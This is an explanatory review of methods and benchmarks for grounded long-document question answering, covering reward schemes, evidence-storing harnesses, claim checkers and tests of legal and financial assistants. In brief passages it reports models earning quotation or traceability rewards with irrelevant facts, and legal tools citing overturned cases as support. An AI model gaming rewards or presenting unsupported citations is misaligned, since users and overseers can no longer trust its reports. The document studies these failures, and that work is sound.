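LongR rewards each quotation separately, but the amendment matters because of what it does to the definition on page 12. Gao and Marttinen (2026), in *MAVEN*, reward changes to a set of evidence instead. Their model can add a passage to the set, drop one, explain how two passages fit together, or answer. A second, unchanging model then measures how much the set helps it predict the correct answer:

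value = 1 − (loss on the correct answer with the evidence) / (loss without it)

Suppose the loss on "No, the company will exceed the limit" is 1.0 without evidence. With pages 12 and 187 it might rise to 1.2, since those pages point to the wrong answer, and with the amendment it might fall to 0.2. The value goes from 0 to −0.2 and then to 0.8. The reward for adding a passage has two parts:

add reward = 0.6 × (immediate change in value) + 0.4 × (value the final set would lose without the passage)

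The first part cannot exceed 0.3 in either direction before weighting. Adding the amendment would thus earn 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.58. The second part is for passages that look useless at first. The definition on page 12 may not help until the model has found the limit, but it still earns credit at the end. Dropping a passage earns the resulting change in value, with the same cap, so discarding a misleading clause pays and discarding a necessary one costs. Linking two passages, i and j, earns a reward if they are worth more together than separately:

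link reward = V(all) − V(all but i) − V(all but j) + V(all but i and j)

Here V is the value of the final set, and a negative result counts as zero.

The researchers trained three models on 9,000 questions with texts of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. The table gives their overall scores on LongBench v2. The researchers also rewarded the model in the third column for selecting the passages marked as evidence.

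| Model | Before training | Answer reward | Answer and evidence reward | MAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.9 | 32.0 | 33.0 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38.0 | 38.8 | 40.1 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 43.7 | 43.5 | 44.6 | 48.8 |

Prompting the models to add, drop and link passages, without rewarding each action, raised scores by at most 0.2 points over those in the third column.

Gao and Marttinen evaluated the selected evidence separately, on 150 held-out questions with marked passages. For Qwen2.5-14B, the final set came to include over 85% of the necessary passages and fewer distractors than with the simpler evidence reward. Removing the reward for dropping passages left the most distractors in the set, removing the link reward made the evidence less complete, and removing the add reward hurt the answers most. The held-out questions came from the same sources as the training data,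 and their distractors were made the same way, so the improvement could be smaller on real contracts.

### Checking each step

A trace can have good evidence and still contain a step that doesn't use it. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks every step, and counts a step as supported if it uses only the passages that the dataset marks as necessary. Training reinforces only the supported steps in responses that score above average, and discourages only the unsupported steps in responses that score below average. A wrong conclusion therefore doesn't count against the supported steps before it.

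The score itself depends on how often the model was right and wrong before training:

- A correct answer earns the original rate of wrong answers.
- Declining a question that has an answer earns zero.
- A wrong answer costs the original rate of correct answers.

Llama-3.1-8B originally got 54.1% of MuSiQue questions right and 32.8% wrong, and declined the rest. At those rates, a correct answer receives a reward of 0.328 and a wrong one a penalty of 0.541. Guessing therefore has a higher expected reward than declining only if the guess has at least a 62% chance of being right.

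The researchers tested the method on three sets of multi-hop questions, some of them unanswerable because a necessary document was missing. Correctly declining such a question counts as a correct answer. These are the averages for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 16.2% |
| Ordinary reward for correct answers | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| Adjusted reward only | 79.8% | 8.8% |
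| Step check only | 77.8% | 12.0% |
| Both | 82.4% | 7.3% |

For this model, the full method gave no more correct answers than ordinary training, but it gave half as many wrong ones. It also raised the share of supported steps from 51.4% to 82.5% during training, while ordinary training hardly changed that share. This is one of the clearest gains in grounding in these studies, but it was measured on the training questions with much the same check that determined the reward. On mathematics problems outside the training data, the share rose by only 6.5 points.

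The method needs training data with marked evidence, and the texts are far shorter than a loan agreement. A strict check could also discourage useful reasoning about a long document. If the model reads the summary on page 40 and explains why it doesn't apply, that step may count as unsupported because the summary is outside the marked evidence.

### Quotations that are enough to answer from

An exact and relevant quotation may still be insufficient, as with the response that quotes pages 12 and 187 but misses the amendment. Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *REFACT*, reward evidence that is sufficient. They first fine-tuned Qwen3 models on traces that restate facts from the text between numbered tags, then used this reward:

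reward = 0.1 × format + 0.5 × correct answer + 0.1 × traceability + 0.3 × answerability

Traceability means that the restated facts appear in the marked evidence. Answerability means that GPT-4o can work out the correct answer from the restated facts alone. The two quotations without the amendment would pass the traceability test but fail the answerability test, because they lead to the wrong answer.

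The results on five sets of questions from LongBench, an earlier version of LongBench v2, show a larger change in the evidence than in the answers:

| Model | Answer F1 | Evidence F1 | Facts restated | Tokens in trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 53.0 → 55.3 | 36.4 → 45.2 | 25 → 9 | 969 → 401 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.0 → 58.4 | 41.2 → 51.0 | 22 → 7 | 1,177 → 677 |

Answer F1 measures how much the words of the answer overlap with those of the correct answer. Evidence F1 compares the restated facts with the marked evidence. The trained models' traces contain far fewer facts to check, and more of them match the marked evidence. On the harder LongBench v2, accuracy did not improve for either model (27.7% to 27.6% and 35.9% to 35.4%), although the responses were much shorter.

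Rewarding traceability without answerability often lowered scores. For Qwen3-8B, adding a traceability reward to the format and answer rewards lowered the LongBench average from 57.5 to 56.5, while adding both traceability and answerability raised it to 58.4. The smaller model showed the same pattern on LongBench, but on LV-Eval, a benchmark with texts of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, adding traceability without answerability raised its score by about a point. A model can earn the traceability reward by restating any marked fact, even one that doesn't settle the question.

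### Whether the quotations do any work

A reward for quotations may teach a model to add them to an answer that it would have given anyway. LongR rewards a good quotation even if the final answer is wrong, and its second model does not use the answer. MAVEN and REFACT test whether the evidence leads to the correct answer, but they use a different model from the one being trained. If GPT-4o can work out the answer from three clauses, the clauses are sufficient, but the trained model may have reached the same answer without them.

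Yu and colleagues examined part of this problem. On needle tests, LongR's traces were about as long as those of a model trained with the ordinary rewards and cited about as many irrelevant passages, so the model had not learned to copy text indiscriminately. The researchers also tested the reward itself on a document with two random identifiers. Quoting the identifier that the question asked about always earned more than quoting the other. However, irrelevant quotations still earned a positive reward, so a model that can't find the evidence gains by quoting something else. Sentences with rare names, numbers or details from the document scored on average only 0.25 to 0.40 less than the evidence.

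These tests are evidence against padding, at least on texts with one relevant fact, but they don't show whether the model uses what it quotes. The higher answer scores are indirect evidence that it does, since quotations the model ignored should not improve accuracy. But the reward may instead have taught the model to search the document better, with the quotations as a by-product.

Jin and colleagues came closer to an intervention test by giving models texts that contradict well-known facts. On single-hop questions, Qwen3-8B gave the well-known answer instead of the one in the text 20.8% of the time before training, 13.1% after REFACT training, and 19.0% after training on LongAlign. The REFACT model's answers therefore depended more on the supplied text, but the model could have taken them straight from the text without using its own restatement.

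FaithRL calls a reasoning step "faithful" if the marked evidence supports it, which does not establish causal faithfulness (that the step influenced the answer). Gao and Marttinen warn that MAVEN's traces may not be faithful explanations. The tests of LongRePS, LongForge and LongFinanceQA, and the main tests of ProxyCoT, measured answers.

A direct test would be to edit a quotation in a trained model's reasoning trace without changing the document. The edit would have to come before the model writes a conclusion, since the model might otherwise repeat that conclusion as its answer. If such edits changed the answer more often than in a model trained without the quotation reward, the reward would have made the answers depend more on the quotations.

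## Comparisons of systems that search, record evidence and check claims in several passes

The bank could use software that calls a model repeatedly to search the loan agreement, store what it finds and check the finished answer, instead of sending the whole agreement to the model once. On collections too large for any context window, such systems answer far more questions correctly than a model given the results of one search. When the documents fit in the window, the gains are smaller and less consistent. The software can also lose the amendment on page 231 at any of the added steps.

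### What a single search leaves out

In ordinary RAG, a program cuts the documents into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question in the same way, then gives the model the passages whose numbers are most similar to the question's. Banerjee and colleagues tested this on the collection they used for their news experiment, which contains 609 articles and 2,255 answerable questions.

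The top ten passages contained at least one required fact for 82% of the questions, but every required fact for only 19%. A passage ranks highly if it resembles the question, and some necessary passages, such as the amendment on page 231, don't resemble it.

The search had to return many passages to find every required fact for most questions. In a sample of 50 questions, it found all the facts for 28% of them with ten passages, 58% with 50 and 90% with 200.

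On the same sample, with ten passages and a prompt that required citations, GPT-5 answered 60% of the questions correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 48% and Gemini 3 Flash 44%. In the earlier test with complete articles, they scored 86%, 82% and 78%. The difference overstates the advantage of reading complete articles, because the models in that test were given every article with a required fact and only 20 others, while the search program had to choose from all 609. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge this. The test with complete articles is closer to the work of an analyst who already has the right agreement than to that of one who has to find it in the bank's archive.

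The citation scoring apparently didn't require citations for facts that the search missed, since those facts had no line numbers to cite. With four passages, GPT-5 answered correctly with complete citations on 34% of the questions, even though the search had found all the facts for only 14%. With complete articles, it achieved a lower score of 28%.

Banerjee and colleagues also compared the methods more fairly by giving both the same 11 research papers for each question, one with the evidence and ten distractors. The search program returned three paragraphs, and GPT-5 graded each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. On the 38 answerable questions, all five models scored 0.05 to 0.13 points higher with full reading than with the better of two search versions, equivalent to only two to five more correct answers per model. In a larger test with 150 answerable questions, three open models scored 0.07 to 0.24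 points higher with full reading.

Including the 12 questions without answers narrowed the gap, and GPT-5 even scored higher with search. Models that received only three paragraphs declined to answer more often, which was wrong for answerable questions but correct for those without answers. An average over both kinds of question therefore gives a system credit for failing to find evidence.

Banerjee and colleagues fixed some of the search failures by adding each paper's title to its paragraphs before indexing them. In a version with about 280 papers to search, this raised the share of questions with all their evidence in the top ten results from 43.5% to 61.0%, and closed roughly half of the gap in answer quality between search and full reading. In a bank's archive, labelling each passage with the name of its agreement, and marking amendments as such, should help in the same way.

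### A loop that stores evidence and revises its conclusion

A single search selects the passages before the model has started reasoning. If the model can search again, it can read on page 12 that borrowings exclude lease liabilities and then look for later changes to that rule. Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LongHarness*, describe a system that works this way. It is a harness, meaning a program that gives a model tools and keeps track of its work. The model goes through a loop:

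1. **Search.** It picks the missing information most likely to change the answer and searches for it. The results include short snippets, which it may not cite.
2. **Read.** It opens up to 16,384 tokens of text, and the harness records where the text came from.
3. **Store.** It saves short factual statements, each linked to text that it has opened. It can later correct or withdraw a statement, and the old version can then no longer support the answer.
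4. **Revise.** It updates three lists, which contain established conclusions, plausible hypotheses and missing information.
5. **Answer.** When no missing information could change the result, it submits an answer that cites stored statements.

The model can repeat and mix the first four steps within a limit of 200 turns, 60 searches and a million tokens of reading. If the model listed "Has a later provision changed the definition of Borrowings?" as missing information for the analyst's question, that item would stay on the list until the model had looked. The harness checks that each statement links to text the model has opened, but the model judges whether the statement is accurate. A misquoted definition with a valid link would therefore pass the harness's check.

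Huang and colleagues tested the system on two collections of Treasury documents. One has 697 documents, about 100 million tokens in all, and 133 questions. The other has 1,435 documents and 90 questions, which more often require combining figures from several sources. A third test, AA-LCR, supplies a set of documents with each question, averaging about 99,000 tokens. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers with the same model, GLM-5.3-Flash:

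| System | 697 documents | 1,435 documents | Supplied documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 15.8 | 4.4 | 80.0 |
| Codex | 46.6 | 42.2 | 77.0 |
| Claude Code | 48.1 | 35.6 | 79.0 |
| RLM | 45.1 | 38.9 | 56.0 |
| LongHarness | 60.2 | 61.1 | 84.0 |

For a single answer on the large collections, the model received up to 256,000 tokens of passages from one keyword search. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are coding agents that can search files with ordinary computer commands. RLM lets the model write Python programs that examine the documents and call the model again on parts of them.

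LongHarness raised the score from 15.8% to 60.2% on the smaller collection, but the other systems achieved most of this gain without its evidence store. Repeated searching evidently matters a great deal when the first search is likely to miss something.

The evidence for using a loop is much weaker when the documents fit in the model's context window. On the supplied documents, Codex, Claude Code and RLM all scored lower than answering once. LongHarness scored 4 points higher than answering once, but the score for answering once comes from a different organisation's evaluation. An analyst with one 240-page agreement can't expect gains like those on the Treasury collections.

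LongHarness kept its lead on those collections over three runs, averaging 59.9% on the smaller one, compared with 49.4% for Claude Code, and 59.6% on the larger one, compared with 41.1% for Codex. The size of the lead depends on the model, though. With Qwen3.8-Flash, LongHarness led Codex on the larger collection by 1.1 points, or one question.

To see which parts of the design helped, Huang and colleagues removed or changed them one at a time:

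| Version | 697 documents | 1,435 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 60.2 | 61.1 |
| No evidence store or conclusion lists | 55.6 | 53.3 |
| Evidence store without conclusion lists | 54.9 | 51.7 |
| Evidence can be added but not corrected | 56.4 | 51.1 |
| No instruction to search for missing information | 55.6 | 53.3 |
| Free-form notes instead of conclusion lists | 53.4 | 53.3 |

Every change lowered the score, and by more on the larger collection. But removing both the store and the lists lowered the score about as much as removing the lists alone, so the results don't show how much each part contributes. With 133 and 90 questions, differences of one or two points between versions amount to one to three answers.

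Codex failed a question that required the geometric mean of 80 monthly spending figures. It used 4,100 for May 1942, later identified 4,400 as the correct figure, but still submitted the old result. This resembles the intervention tests in which models repeated an outdated conclusion despite newer evidence. LongHarness stored the corrected figure before calculating and got the right answer.

Huang and colleagues also had a model examine each failure to find where it arose. On the smaller collection, which has 100 million tokens, Claude Code and LongHarness each found all the required evidence for 85.0% of the questions. Even when they had found and adopted the evidence, LongHarness gave the exact answer in only 80.8% of cases and Claude Code in 66.0%.

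### Answering from tables and graphs

Some systems convert the documents into a table or graph, then answer from that. *Long-Document QA with Chain-of-Structured-Thought and Fine-Tuned SLMs* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, LiteCoST, in which a model chooses a structure to suit the question. To compare companies' assets, for instance, it might set up a table with columns for company, assets and year. It then writes out its steps as it extracts the values, converts them to common units and fills in the rows. A separate model call answers the question from the finished table.

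On financial questions from the Loong benchmark, four models scored 8.5 to 12.4 points higher with LiteCoST's structured data than with the raw documents. However, the procedure for making training examples uses the correct answers to check the extracted data. If the data in this comparison went through the same check, the reported gain is larger than an analyst would get, because an analyst wouldn't have the answer in advance.

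Liang and colleagues also trained small models to do the extraction, with GPT-4o answering from their output. GPT-4o scored 79.9 with the 7-billion-parameter model's extractions and 79.3 with its own, and using the smaller model cut the time per question from 21 seconds to 12. On legal questions, the two scores were only 44.9 and 42.1. The researchers excluded open-ended narrative questions from the method because such questions don't suit a table.

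A table removes distractors, but, as with the earlier two-pass prompts, the answering call can't recover anything the extraction step left out. If that step misses the amendment, the answer will be wrong however carefully the model reasons from the table.

*SLIDERS* (Joshi, Shethia and colleagues, 2026) extracts records from every relevant part of a document collection into a database and stores the source text beside each value. A model then writes database commands to merge duplicates and resolve contradictions. On 100 quarterly financial filings totalling 36 million tokens, the system scored 55.2%, compared with 35.8% without the merging step.

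When the extracted records included the right value, the system selected it about 80% of the time. Most wrong values occurred because the system had not kept the correct record. In a separate test on research questions, 5 of 15 failures came from an incorrect evidence table and 8 from incorrect reasoning over the final table.

Extraction can also add false information. Joshi and colleagues found that when a passage contains nothing for a column, a model may invent a plausible value because the required format leaves little room for a blank. They therefore have the model decide whether a passage is relevant before extracting anything from it. This prevents some inventions, but if the model wrongly judged the amendment irrelevant, it would never enter the database.

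*EnSI-RAG* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reduces the risk by using the extracted records only as an index. Each record names an entity, its type and a detail about it, and points to the original passage. A record for the loan agreement might show only that page 231 amends the term "Borrowings", but the answering model would still see the words about lease liabilities because it reads the passage itself. The search can still miss page 231 if no record points to it.

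EnSI-RAG scored 71.8 on Oolong, a benchmark that requires combining many pieces of information from a long text, compared with 64.7 for SLIDERS. It also scored higher on Loong, 84.6 against 78.6. However, Meng and colleagues took the SLIDERS scores from the earlier paper and may have used different Loong questions.

Building the index took about 157,000 input tokens per question, averaged over the test questions, while searching and answering took about 6,100. A single reading of the 240-page agreement takes about 115,000. Building the index is worthwhile only if many questions share the same documents.

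### Separate claim checkers

Chain-of-Verification, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2023, was an early method for checking a model's answer in a separate step. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to check its facts, answers those questions and then revises the draft. In the stricter versions, the model can't see the draft while it answers the checking questions, so it is less likely to repeat its own mistakes. The original tests mostly used facts the model recalled from training, so they are weak evidence of how well the method checks claims against a document such as a contract.

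Later checkers compare claims with source texts. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) does this for answers produced in several stages, such as a summary of summaries, and traces an unsupported claim to the stage where it probably entered. If an answer misstated the leverage ratio, this could help a developer tell whether the error came from the extraction step or the final calculation.

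*GauntletScore*, by Hobbs and Hinson (2026), gives detailed error rates for a claim checker sold by the company they founded. The checker breaks a claim into parts and asks two fast models about them. It consults a slower third model unless the first two confidently agree that the source supports the claim, and it counts evidence against a claim only if two models agree. In tests on 29,320 claims from 11 datasets, it accepted 81.9% of the supported claims and caught 77.2% of the unsupported ones, averaged across the datasets. One of the fast models alone accepted 89.1% and caught 66.6%.

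At these average rates, the checker can raise more false alarms than correct warnings. If the analyst's answers contained 100 claims, ten of them unsupported, the checker would flag about eight of the ten. It would also wrongly flag about 16 of the 90 supported claims, so about two-thirds of its warnings would be wrong.

The benchmark is also a weak test of long documents, since 88% of the claims have sources under 800 words. For claims with longer sources, the checker's average of the two rates was 77.4%, compared with 81.0% for sources under 200 words. On full news articles with mostly correct summaries, which are closer to the analyst's situation, the checker caught only 33 of 57 unsupported claims.

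For longer sources, checkers usually search for passages related to each claim, because checking every claim against the full text is expensive. The checker in *DEER* (2025) divides documents into pieces of about 1,000 tokens. In one setting, giving the model four pieces per claim instead of two raised accuracy from 77.0% to 79.3%, but also raised the cost from $0.95 to $1.28. The researchers chose two pieces.

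Other papers try to reduce the cost of checking claims. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) uses a small model to approve claims when its confidence that the source supports them exceeds 99%, and sends the rest to a larger model. *EAVer* (2026) reports that checking claims one at a time leads to many overlapping searches, and trains one model to check the whole response instead. In *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests checkers of bibliographic references, those that could make several lookups cost two to five times as much as a single model call, without proportional gains.

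A checker that searches only for support can also approve the answer that misses the amendment. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* counts a claim as supported if at least one document in scope backs it up, so page 12 would be enough. The checker would also need to search for passages that contradict or amend the claim to catch the mistake.

### What whole-system comparisons leave open

When one of these systems scores higher than another, the reason is often unclear. Joshi and colleagues compared SLIDERS running on GPT-4.1 and its smaller version with RLM running on GPT-5 and its smaller version. On three other benchmarks, they ran RLM with both pairs of models, and changing only the models moved its average score from 61.4 to 66.5.

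Huang and colleagues used the same model in each system they compared, but the systems had different search tools, prompts and limits, such as 30 rounds for RLM and 200 turns for LongHarness. Without its evidence store and conclusion lists, LongHarness still beat Claude Code by 7.5 points on the smaller collection and Codex by 11.1 points on the larger one. The complete system led by 12.0 and 18.9 points, so much of its advantage seems to come from something else, perhaps its search tool or the rest of its instructions.

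The systems also differ in how much text and computation they use. LongHarness could read up to a million tokens per question, while the single-answer model had a window of 256,000. Giving both the same total budget, for instance by letting the simpler system answer several times from different searches, would show whether the loop makes better use of tokens or just uses more.

Higher scores also don't establish causal faithfulness. LongHarness requires the final answer to cite stored statements, but the model's input still includes everything it has read and written. As with DocTrace's graph, the citations may match the answer without having led to it. Removing the store lowered accuracy, so the store helped on average, but that doesn't show which answers depended on the statements they cited. A tester could check this by changing the limit from 3.5 to 4.0 in the store, leaving the earlier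 passages alone, and asking for the answer again.

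## Tests of document assistants in legal and financial work

A bank that buys a document assistant usually can't choose its prompt, because the vendor writes the instructions, picks the model and runs the search. The analyst sees an answer with links. Several groups have tested these products, and the models behind them, on questions from legal and financial work. The products often score as well as lawyers or better, but some of their citations don't support their answers. Newer models still fail most tasks when graders require every detail to be right. Few of these tests vary the reasoning, so they provide little evidence on whether writing out reasoning steps caused a success or a failure.

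### Legal research tools with linked citations

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two largest legal research companies in the United States, began selling AI assistants in late 2023. The assistants use RAG, and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three of these tools on 202 legal questions, which they registered in advance so they couldn't choose questions based on the results.

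They first judged whether each answer was correct, and a single false statement made it incorrect. They then checked whether the sources cited in the correct answers supported the main claims. Applied to the loan agreement, their categories would work like this:

| Answer to the leverage question | Category | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| The company will exceed the limit, citing pages 12, 187 and 231 | Correct and grounded | Accurate |
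| The same answer, citing a notice clause on page 90 | Correct but misgrounded | Hallucination |
| The same answer without citations | Correct but ungrounded | Incomplete |
| The company will stay within the limit, citing pages 12 and 187 | Incorrect | Hallucination |
| No answer | Refusal | Incomplete |

Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately. Two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, answered about 42% and 19% accurately. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on a third of the questions, while Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each did so on about one in six. That rate makes Ask Practical Law AI look more reliable than it was, because 62% of its responses were incomplete. Nearly half of its remaining answers contained a hallucination, compared with 44% for Westlaw's tool and about 21% for Lexis+ AI.

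The "accurate" category resembles joint accuracy but is more lenient, since an answer that covered only part of the question could still count as correct. The researchers also included 22 questions with a false premise, such as a request for a case in which a pedestrian was charged with stealing sunlight from solar panels. The tools were most accurate on these questions, so false premises don't explain the high error rates.

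Some errors closely resemble the missed amendment. Lexis+ AI explained when police may search a car for a driver's documents by relying on a California case, *Arturo D.*, and cited *People v. Lopez* as support, although *Lopez* overturned *Arturo D.* In another answer, the tool described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited the case in which the state's supreme court struck that law down. Both cited cases exist, so a program that checks only whether a source exists would have accepted them.

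The error rates are old, however. The researchers ran their questions between March and May 2024, when Westlaw's tool appears to have used GPT-4. For this reason, LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the results with caution. The categories are still useful for testing current products.

### Assistants compared with lawyers

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, has compared AI legal assistants with lawyers working without AI. Of the seven tasks in its first report, from February 2025, answering questions about supplied documents is the closest to the bank analyst's work. Harvey's assistant answered 94.8% of these questions correctly, according to LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First of Its Kind Benchmark Study* (2025). Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that two other tools, Vincent AI and Oliver,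 also beat the lawyers on this task.

Vendors could choose which tasks to enter, and LexisNexis withdrew from all of its tasks after Vals had written the report. The scores therefore come from vendors who were willing to publish them, on tasks they thought suited their products.

In July 2025, Vals AI collected answers to 200 questions for its second report, the *VLAIR* study of legal research. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity and suitability for a client 10%. Three legal products and ChatGPT scored 74–78%, and the lawyers who answered the questions scored 69%.

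Vals also reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers won by an average of 9 points where they did better. Those margins would give the AI products an overall lead of about 21 points, but the overall scores differ by only 5 to 9 points. The margins may come from a different calculation, so the overall scores are safer to rely on.

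The legal products averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but scored 6 points higher for their sources. ChatGPT sometimes reported that it couldn't find a particular law or judgment, answered from its training anyway and earned partial credit. Under Vals's weights, an answer with perfect content but no valid source could still score 60%. Magesh and colleagues would have classed such an answer as incomplete, so the two studies' percentages aren't comparable.

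The questions also left out some of the harder parts of research. Vals told each participant which jurisdiction to search and allowed no follow-up questions. Most prompts seem to have been direct questions with a single answer, according to Mondaq's *Human vs Machine vs Legal Machine*. Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction. Selection also affected this report, because one major vendor took part but didn't want its results made public, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025).

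### The right figure from the wrong year

A company's financial statements use nearly the same words every year, so an assistant can easily take a figure from the wrong one. Seekr, a company that sells software for tracing AI answers to their sources, tested this with 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements. Sugue (2026), in *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval*, gives the results for two open models:

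| What the model received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct statement | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| The correct statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Results of a search across all statements | 37.1% | 30.4% |

The last row covers only the questions that the models answered, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. Most of the drop occurred because the search selected the wrong statement.

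With similar statements added, Llama answered eight fewer questions correctly and Qwen four fewer. Qwen's drop is small enough to be chance, but both results fit the earlier experiments in which competing passages lowered accuracy. Both models date from 2024, and neither is a reasoning model. A current model that reasons before answering might check the year more carefully, but the test didn't include one.

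Seekr concluded that the models sometimes relied on the wrong statement even when they had the right one. It has a commercial interest in this finding, because its product is meant to detect such errors. According to Seekr's *Context attribution*, the software removes sources and measures how much each claim in the answer changes. This is a form of intervention test, but Seekr warns that its scores don't guarantee causation. Duplicate figures are a problem, as in other removal tests, because annual statements usually print last year's figure beside this year's.

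Several financial benchmarks test for this kind of mistake. In one question from *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026), the model has to calculate a company's operating expenses for the twelve months up to 30 June 2025. It receives statements for six periods in random order, and statements for the parent company alone. The half-year statement ending on 30 June 2025 is a distractor, presumably because the question uses announcement dates and the company had not yet published that statement. A model that only matches the date in the question would choose this statement.

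*FrontierFinance* (2026) gives a score of zero to any answer that uses the wrong filing or fiscal period, however good the rest is. This is harsh, but an analyst would treat a leverage ratio based on last year's limit the same way.

Source documents sometimes contain errors. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) has 70 tasks on scanned Treasury records, and 60 of them have a known wrong answer based on a misprinted or misread figure. One task asks how much the Census Bureau's net outlays for salaries and expenses changed from fiscal 1979 to fiscal 1980. The correct answer is 9.11%, but a model that uses the printed 1979 subtotal gets 9.13% and would be marked wrong even if it quoted the subtotal exactly and cited the right page. Three other tasks have a known wrong answer taken from another edition of the records.

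Misread units can cause much larger errors. A table may print 320 with a note elsewhere that amounts are in millions, and a model that misses the note will be wrong by a factor of a million. Thomson Reuters' *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds* reports a study in which models made fewer such mistakes when they read company filings in XBRL, a machine-readable format that gives every amount in full. Models also made more mistakes with footnotes than with the main statements. A prompt for financial documents should therefore ask for the unit and period with each quoted figure.

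Answer keys can also be faulty. OfficeQA Pro, a benchmark from the software company Databricks, has 133 questions about 89,000 pages of Treasury Bulletins. *TreasuryQA Bench* audited seven of OfficeQA Pro's questions and found one whose official answer a model could not have reached from the extracted text. Seven questions are too few to estimate how common such errors are, but they limit how high any system can score. Needl.ai's *AskNeedl on the OfficeQA Pro benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's agent answered 64.66% of the questions exactly, at $0.98 and 2 minutes 22 seconds per question.

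### Meeting every requirement

Professionals often need an answer that covers several points, and a lease summary that omits one obligation may be useless. GDP.pdf, a benchmark from the data company Surge AI, tests whether models give complete answers. It has 100 tasks from ten fields, including finance, law and insurance, which professionals wrote from their own work. According to Epoch AI's *GDP.pdf*, a model passes a task only if its answer meets every criterion in that task's grading list.

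When the *GDP.pdf* benchmark launched, GPT-5.5 met 76.76% of the criteria on average but passed only 25% of the tasks, according to Surge AI. Later models do somewhat better on Surge AI's leaderboard, where GPT-6.1 Sol scores 35% and GPT-6 Astra 34.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 30.7%, although it gets 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

These scores are low partly by design, because the benchmark includes only questions that at least two leading models had failed. The results therefore don't show how often a model would fail an ordinary request. Under the pass rule, an answer that misses a minor detail also fails, just as one that reverses a conclusion does.

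Surge AI applied the same rule to spreadsheets in *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026), which tested 20 model configurations on 70 workplace requests about complete workbooks, using 791 criteria. Some criteria require the model to find every item that fits a description, and others require it to list nothing extra. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest pass rate, at 38.3% of attempts, and the median pass rate was 19.3%.

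Requests in this benchmark have about 11 criteria on average. A model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each one would meet all 11 about 40% of the time, so a model with a 38.3% pass rate could still get most details right. An analyst needs to know which details the model misses, and a single pass rate doesn't show that.

Some professional tasks don't test the use of documents. GDPval, a benchmark covering 44 occupations, includes a task that asks for a form to assess the risk of giving federal grants to applicants. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) notes that the public version supplies no reference documents and only names the relevant federal rules. A good score on that task would be little evidence that a model can find a clause in a 240-page agreement.

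### Comparisons that hide the reasoning

Lexis+ AI was more accurate than Westlaw's tool in 2024, but the reason is unclear. The products searched different databases and wrote answers of different lengths. LexisNexis says each prompt goes through at least five "checkpoints" but has published little about what they do, and they may or may not involve written reasoning.

The legal tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but that doesn't show whether written steps helped, because GPT-4 had no legal database to search. Its prompt also included an instruction not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which may have led it to guess more. Only the vendor could run a controlled comparison with and without written steps, because a customer can reword the question but can't remove the vendor's instructions.

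GDP.pdf allows a narrower comparison, because the evaluation company Artificial Analysis runs some models at more than one reasoning setting. Gemini 4 Neon passed 33.4% of attempts at the high setting and 32.8% at medium, according to Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark*. With five attempts at each of 100 tasks, the difference is three attempts in 500. More reasoning evidently made little difference to the pass rate, though the model may have met more of the individual criteria at the high setting. Both settings use reasoning, so the result doesn't show how the model would do without it.

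### Whether anyone opens the citations

There is little direct evidence on how often professionals check an assistant's citations, but court cases provide some indirect evidence. By October 2025, Vals AI had counted over 370 reported cases worldwide in which people had used AI to prepare court submissions with invented citations, incorrect legal analysis or both. At least some of these people can't have checked the citations, because looking up an invented one would have shown that the case didn't exist. But this count isn't enough to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many submissions involved AI or how many errors went unnoticed.

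Magesh and colleagues point out that to catch a misgrounded answer, a lawyer has to read the source, judge its authority and compare it with the claim. Longer answers take longer to check, and Westlaw's averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. If the bank's analyst asks fifty questions, and each answer cites three pages that take two minutes each to check, checking every answer takes five hours. An analyst without that much time might reasonably check the answers that affect a lending decision and a sample of the rest.

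*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) also audited investment reports written by human analysts, which could be hard to check too because they often lacked citations. GPT-5.2 searched the web for evidence on each claim. For one firm, it confirmed 75.93% of the claims, could not verify 19.35% and classed 4.72% as errors, although many of these came from rounding or conflicting sources. An AI report that links each claim to a page can save readers much of that searching if the links lead to good sources. One AI report in the study cited a post on X for a claim about Amazon's advertising revenue instead of the company's own filing.
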